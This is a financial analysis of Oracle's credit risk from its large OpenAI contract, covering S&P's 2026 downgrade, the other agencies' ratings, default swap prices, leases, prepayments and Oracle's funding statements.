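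When S&P downgraded Oracle in July 2026, it wrote that if OpenAI could not pay, Oracle might be unable to exit its data centre leases, or might have to re-let the sites on worse terms (PPC Land). Oracle similarly warns in its annual report that it might be unable to re-let or repurpose such capacity on acceptable terms if a key customer failed to pay or renew, and that some customers may have a lot of debt. Oracle does not name these customers, but Bloomberg's analysis, as reported secondhand, identified OpenAI as the main one.

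OpenAI might keep using some sites after a default, because it can't run ChatGPT without computers and would try to keep paying for those it needed most. Under U.S. bankruptcy law, a company reorganising can keep some contracts and reject others. A supplier whose contract is rejected can claim damages, but usually has to wait with the other unsecured creditors and may recover only part of the sum. Oracle generally does not ask customers for collateral against their bills. Its position would also depend on the contract's unpublished termination terms, which could become public through a bondholder lawsuit that a New York judge allowed to proceed on December 2, 2026 (Ehsan).

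### Whether other customers would take the space

Oracle's main reply is that it can move capacity from one customer to another within hours. It has some evidence that customers want the capacity. In the quarter to August 2026, 97.9% of its AI chips were in use. Magouyrk said that Oracle renewed or resold all the chip contracts that expired in the quarter at prices 20% higher, although most of the chips were at least four years old.

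The price increase is the more impressive result, since many critics expect AI chips to lose value quickly. If chips stay in demand for longer than one contract, Oracle can also delay buying replacements. But chips that were four years old in the summer of 2026 date from before ChatGPT's release, when Oracle's AI business was small, so Oracle had to find customers for only a modest number of them, and computing was in short supply.

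OpenAI's contract covers 4.5 gigawatts, more than twice the AI capacity Oracle delivered in the 15 months through August. Oracle delivered a record 850 megawatts in the August quarter, which Magouyrk said was 73% of what it had delivered in the whole previous fiscal year, so the two periods total about 2 gigawatts. Oracle may be able to reassign a working computer within hours, but finding other customers for 4.5 gigawatts would take much longer. Unfinished buildings would be even harder to re-let.

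In the 35% margin example, Oracle would have to fill 65% of the space at the original price to cover its costs before interest. If prices had fallen by 20%, it would have to fill 81%.

If investors stopped funding AI companies in general and OpenAI failed as a result, prices for computing capacity would probably fall, because many of Oracle's possible replacement tenants depend on the same investors. S&P warned that demand could fall if the leading AI developers could not raise money or stopped subsidising their customers. It expected Oracle to do worse in a downturn than other large cloud companies, because Oracle depends more on outside customers and has less computing work of its own to put in empty data centres.

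Oracle would also have to compete for tenants. SpaceX has leased computing capacity to Anthropic and Alphabet, and S&P thought Meta might do the same. The Anthropic deal was a 180-day lease that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice, according to PPC Land. If replacement tenants insisted on similar terms, Oracle would be paying for 15-year leases with revenue from contracts that last a few months.

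OpenAI could also fail for reasons of its own. If its users moved to Anthropic or Google, those companies would need more computing, and Oracle could re-let much of the space, perhaps at a good price. Oracle's recent results are reasonable evidence that it could do this, but weak evidence of how it would fare in a general downturn in 2029, because they come from a time when almost everyone in the industry was short of capacity.

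### Prepayments and customer-supplied chips

Oracle has less to lose under its newer contracts, in which customers prepay for chips or supply their own. If a customer that has prepaid later defaults, Oracle has the chips and has borrowed less to buy them. If the customer supplied the chips, Oracle has no money invested in them, but the customer or its creditors might take them away, leaving Oracle to equip the building again. Under both arrangements Oracle still owes rent on the building, and the lease can have ten or more years left when a customer defaults.

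The prepaid and customer-supplied parts of Oracle's big AI contracts came to $75 billion in June 2026, according to Oracle (2026). In the August quarter, prepayments reduced Oracle's capital expenditure from about $28 billion to $18 billion. Oracle expects to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in fiscal 2027, with no more than $70 billion from its own funds (龙).

The original OpenAI contract may have no such protection. Oracle described these arrangements in March 2026 to explain backlog added months after the OpenAI deal, and S&P also associated prepayments with recent contracts. The $75 billion could exclude OpenAI's original contract entirely, because Oracle's backlog grew by $114 billion in the February and May quarters, mostly through the newer contracts. Unless OpenAI's contract has similar terms, Oracle has to pay for both the buildings and the chips.

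## How rating agencies and investors judge the risk, and how Oracle has answered

Oracle borrows heavily and signs long leases to serve OpenAI. Doubts about OpenAI can therefore raise Oracle's costs years before OpenAI misses a payment.

### How one customer affects a credit rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. BBB- (Baa3 at Moody's) is the lowest investment-grade rating, and anything below it is junk. Agencies closely watch leverage, which is debt divided by yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. If a big customer pays less, earnings fall but the debt doesn't, so leverage rises.

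S&P forecasts that Oracle's leverage will peak at 4.4. To illustrate with invented round numbers, suppose Oracle had $220 billion of debt and $50 billion of such earnings, which gives that ratio. If OpenAI paid $5 billion less a year and Oracle's costs didn't change, leverage would rise to 4.9. A shortfall of only $1.1 billion would raise it to 4.5, the level at which S&P might cut Oracle's rating to junk. If OpenAI were paying Oracle $60 billion a year, that shortfall would equal about a week of payments. A single late payment would not matter much, though, to an agency that looks at several years.

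Agencies also judge how dependable Oracle's earnings are. Oracle used to earn most of its money from software that customers seldom replace. A growing share now comes from cloud infrastructure, which depends much more on customers staying solvent. According to PPC Land, cloud infrastructure supplied 27% of revenue in fiscal 2026, and S&P expects it to supply almost 60% by fiscal 2028.

A lower rating then adds to Oracle's costs. Ranganathan reports that the terms of $14 billion of debt for a data centre campus in Michigan, and the interest rate on a separate $10 billion credit line, depend explicitly on Oracle's rating. Oracle has also warned investors that a downgrade could affect the terms of its data centre leases.

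### S&P's downgrade in July 2026

On July 9, 2026, S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB-, one notch above junk. It had warned of a possible cut a year earlier. When it made the cut, it said it had underestimated how much the AI business would cost.

| S&P's forecast for fiscal 2027 | Earlier | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $60 billion | $90 billion to $95 billion (Oracle's guidance) |
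| Free cash flow | −$24 billion | nearly −$42 billion |
| Leverage | 4.8 | around 4.5 |

The leverage forecast improved even though spending rose, partly because Oracle was selling shares. It had issued $5 billion of preferred stock in February that must later convert into ordinary shares, and it planned to sell another $20 billion of equity during 2026. The new leverage forecast was still above 4, S&P's limit for the old rating.

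S&P's reasons included heavy spending, an uncertain path to profit, a fast-changing industry and high customer concentration, according to Caixin's *标普下调甲骨文长期发行人信用评级至BBB-* (2026). The concern about concentration is mostly about OpenAI, which S&P put at roughly half of Oracle's backlog. S&P wrote that OpenAI's ability to pay depends on raising outside money and on its models remaining market leaders. The weak reception of GPT-6.2 in November is a bad sign for both its fundraising and its market position.

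S&P also tracks how much OpenAI has committed to spend with data centre operators and chipmakers, and treats those commitments as a sign of OpenAI's prospects. The sign is ambiguous, because a company that expects to grow will order more computing, but OpenAI must pay for every new order from the same cash it needs to pay Oracle.

S&P could cut the rating again if it expects leverage to stay above 4.5, or if it stops believing that Oracle is on a path to positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029. It could also cut the rating if it takes a more negative view of Oracle's AI strategy or of the AI industry. The first two conditions depend heavily on OpenAI's payments, although S&P doesn't name OpenAI in any of them. The last would let S&P act before those payments are due.

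The $260 billion of leases that have not yet begun make Oracle's leverage figures hard to interpret. PPC Land writes that S&P adds these commitments to Oracle's debt, but S&P's ratio can't include the whole sum. Oracle's reported debt of $129.5 billion was about 4.3 times its earnings in fiscal 2026, which implies earnings of roughly $30 billion. Adding $260 billion would raise the ratio to about 13, while S&P's estimate for May was 3.6. Most of the leases will presumably enter the ratio as they start, and Oracle's earnings will have to grow to keep it below 4.5.

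### Moody's and Fitch

Moody's raised the concentration problem first, in its September 2025 comments on Oracle's large AI contracts. In a February 2026 note, it wrote that no other big cloud company was "as leveraged or cash flow negative as Oracle" at the start of its AI construction, and that leverage might temporarily approach 5.

| Agency | Rating | Notches above junk | What could lead to a cut |
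|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | BBB-, stable outlook | 1 | Leverage staying above 4.5, or no path to positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029 |
| Moody's | Baa2, negative outlook | 2 | It expects leverage to rise and could lower the rating |
| Fitch | BBB | 2 | Leverage staying above 3.5, or above 4 with rent included |

The Moody's and Fitch ratings are as of early August 2026, and no later change by either agency is known. S&P still rated Oracle BBB- on December 4. The agencies calculate leverage differently, so their limits are not directly comparable, but S&P's forecast peak leverage of 4.4 would exceed both of Fitch's limits if Fitch forecast a similar figure.

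Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley, said in the summer that a second agency might downgrade Oracle to the lowest investment-grade rating by the end of the year. She saw a fall to junk as a medium-term risk.

### What bond and default swap prices show

By the summer, investors had become more pessimistic than the rating agencies. A week after the downgrade, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that bond investors were already pricing Oracle's debt closer to junk. By early August, Oracle's bonds yielded 7% to 8%, compared with 2.5% to 3.5% for bonds from Alphabet and Amazon. On $10 billion of new bonds, Oracle would pay an extra $500 million a year in interest at a yield of 8% instead of 3%.

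Credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default, measure the risk more directly. Their annual price is quoted in basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the insured sum.

| Date in 2026 | Five-year default swap on Oracle |
|---|---|
| Early August | 215 basis points |
| November 25 | 377 basis points |
| December 4 | 385 basis points |

The August price was already the highest in 18 years. *Credit Markets Brand Oracle (NYSE* (Scott, 2026) gives the November price, and BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, a digest of a Reuters story, gives the December price. The yield on Oracle's bonds due in 2031 also reached 8.47% on December 4.

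At 385 basis points, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt costs $385,000 a year. If lenders get back 40% of their money after a default, as traders usually assume, that price implies a chance of default of about 6.4% a year, or 27% over five years, up from about 16% in August. The true odds are probably lower, because sellers of the insurance charge extra for taking the risk.

The market's reaction on December 4 is the clearest evidence of how much of this is about OpenAI. After news of OpenAI's revenue shortfall, Oracle's shares fell 7.8% and the default swap rose 21 basis points, about an eighth of its total rise since early August.

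Other moves had more to do with Oracle itself. Its shares halved between June and early August, after it reported negative free cash flow and the $260 billion of leases. *Oracle to sell US$20 billion in stocks and bonds* (Hess, 2026) reported that they fell again in November, when Oracle filed plans to sell more shares and bonds. Some of the increase in the price of Oracle's default swaps also reflects worry about AI companies in general. Default swaps on SpaceX, whose best-known computing customers are Anthropic and Alphabet rather than OpenAI, reached a record on the same day in November as Oracle's. Nobody can divide the price neatly between these causes, partly because investors would worry much less about Oracle's debt if they trusted its largest customer to pay.

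### Microsoft has the same customer

OpenAI's weakness alone does not seem to explain these prices. OpenAI has committed $250 billion to Microsoft, not far below the $300 billion it has committed to Oracle, yet default swaps on Oracle's large competitors cost only around 80 basis points in August.

The difference is mainly size. Microsoft had more than $280 billion in revenue in its fiscal 2025, so its OpenAI contract is worth less than one year's sales, while Oracle's is worth about four and a half years of its fiscal 2026 sales. Microsoft's leverage is below 1. It added $80.1 billion of property and equipment in nine months, which is comparable to Oracle's budget for all of fiscal 2027, and it could pay for much more of that from its existing business than Oracle could.

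Microsoft can also use spare computers for its own software and AI products. Unlike Oracle, Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and would lose much of that investment if OpenAI failed, but the loss would be unlikely to threaten its ability to repay its debts.

### The dispute over Oracle's rating

Kevin Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University, thinks S&P should have gone further. In *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, Koharki (2026) quotes S&P's analysts, who said on July 13 that Oracle and SpaceX were "outliers for investment-grade" and that Oracle's AI business had "no moat", meaning no lasting advantage over competitors. S&P also accepted that Oracle's credit measures were not investment grade at the time. It kept Oracle at investment grade because it expected the company to collect cash in years three to five of its contracts and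 wanted to give it time to prove its case.

S&P and Koharki largely agree about the present but disagree about how much credit a company should get for a forecast. The OpenAI contract makes S&P's position harder to defend. If large payments begin in fiscal 2028, the contract's third year starts in June 2029, just after OpenAI would run out of its present cash under its own plans. Oracle's older contracts will reach their profitable years sooner, but the OpenAI contract, its largest, would reach them only if investors first gave OpenAI more money.

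Koharki also objects to S&P's interest forecasts. In S&P's figures, Oracle's debt rises by 412% from fiscal 2022 to fiscal 2028 but its interest costs rise by only 271%, which implies a fall of about 28% in the average interest rate. That looks odd for a company whose bonds now yield 8%. But there could be an innocent explanation, such as S&P counting leases as debt while some of their cost appears as rent instead of interest. Koharki's objection is a reason to ask S&P for its workings, but it is weaker evidence that the rating is wrong.

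Dubitsky makes a more basic complaint, that OpenAI is in effect renting Oracle's credit rating. The banks that financed Oracle's data centres are better protected than if they had lent to OpenAI directly, but that protection depends on how well Oracle could survive losing OpenAI.

Some large investors are calmer. The fund managers T. Rowe Price and Neuberger Berman held Oracle's bonds in August. David Brown of Neuberger told Ranganathan that Oracle had the most strained balance sheet in its sector, but that it was committed to an investment-grade rating and would manage its debts accordingly. Oracle's later share sale supports this view, since selling shares after a steep fall in their price hurts existing shareholders. But Brown was vouching for Oracle's willingness to protect its lenders, not for OpenAI's ability to pay.

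Most share analysts also still rated Oracle a buy in August, which is compatible with the bond market's pessimism. If Oracle's bet succeeds, shareholders could make several times their money, while bondholders would get only their interest and their money back. Brad Briner, North Carolina's state treasurer, made this point about Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, who he said had "bet the company" a few times and succeeded. A 27% chance of default could be worth taking for a shareholder but far too high for someone who bought the bonds as a safe investment.

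The bondholders who are suing Oracle accuse it of hiding its OpenAI risk from them, according to Ehsan.

### Oracle's answers

In February 2026, Oracle said it was "highly confident" in OpenAI's ability to raise money and meet its commitments, but it published no figures to support this. Oracle's opinion carries some weight because it knows the contract terms and may have seen OpenAI's accounts. However, it would probably have expressed confidence even if it had doubts, because OpenAI accounts for half of its backlog.

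Most of its later answers concerned its own finances. At its investor day on October 28, Oracle (2026) set a target of at least $225 billion of revenue in fiscal 2030, which requires growth of about 35% a year, and an operating margin of at least 40%. Together these imply operating profit of $90 billion, more than Oracle's entire revenue in fiscal 2026. (The margin leaves out some costs that standard accounting would include.)

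Oracle also promised to raise no more than $20 billion in new money through fiscal 2030. ServerNews' *Oracle исчерпала многомиллиардный лимит на привлечение заёмных средств* (2026) reports that within a week Oracle filed to raise the full amount, with $10 billion of bonds and $10 billion of shares. The sale did not break the promise, and having the money early is safer than hoping to raise it later, but it used up the whole limit more than three years before the period ends.

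On November 20, one minute after U.S. markets closed, Oracle announced that it had secured all the funding it needed to fulfil its contract with OpenAI. It said the funding included vendor financing, in which a supplier lends the buyer money or lets it pay later, and that any further talks with vendors were only "additional options". It said media reports to the contrary would be wrong. Its shares then rose as much as 3.3% in after-hours trading.

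Oracle did not identify the reports, according to *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026). It referred to reports that "will come out", so it was probably trying to respond to a story about talks with suppliers before it was published. There is no public information on which suppliers were involved or what Oracle was asking them for.

Oracle's claim to be fully funded is plausible, at least for this fiscal year. Oracle had $36.4 billion of cash at the end of August and raised $20 billion in November. Its free cash flow was −$5.4 billion in the August quarter, so S&P's forecast for the year implies a further outflow of about $37 billion by the end of May 2027. Dividends for the remaining three quarters would take about $4 billion. Before any debt repayments or vendor financing, Oracle would then have around $15 billion left, equal to three months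 of OpenAI's payments at $60 billion a year.

This funding pays for construction, so it lowers the risk that Oracle runs out of money halfway and fails to deliver, which would give OpenAI a good reason not to pay. Oracle also reported that Shackelford, its next large campus after Abilene, had all its permits and that the first Nvidia machines there were about to be handed over. None of this is evidence that OpenAI will be able to pay. If it can't, Oracle will have more to lose because it will have spent more by then.

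Oracle's cash targets depend on those bills being paid. It expects positive free cash flow in the second half of fiscal 2028 and more than $30 billion in fiscal 2029, when it plans to start funding its growth without outside money. If OpenAI paid only half of its average annual $60 billion that year and Oracle's costs stayed the same, a free cash flow of $30 billion would fall to zero. S&P expects free cash flow to be positive by that year.
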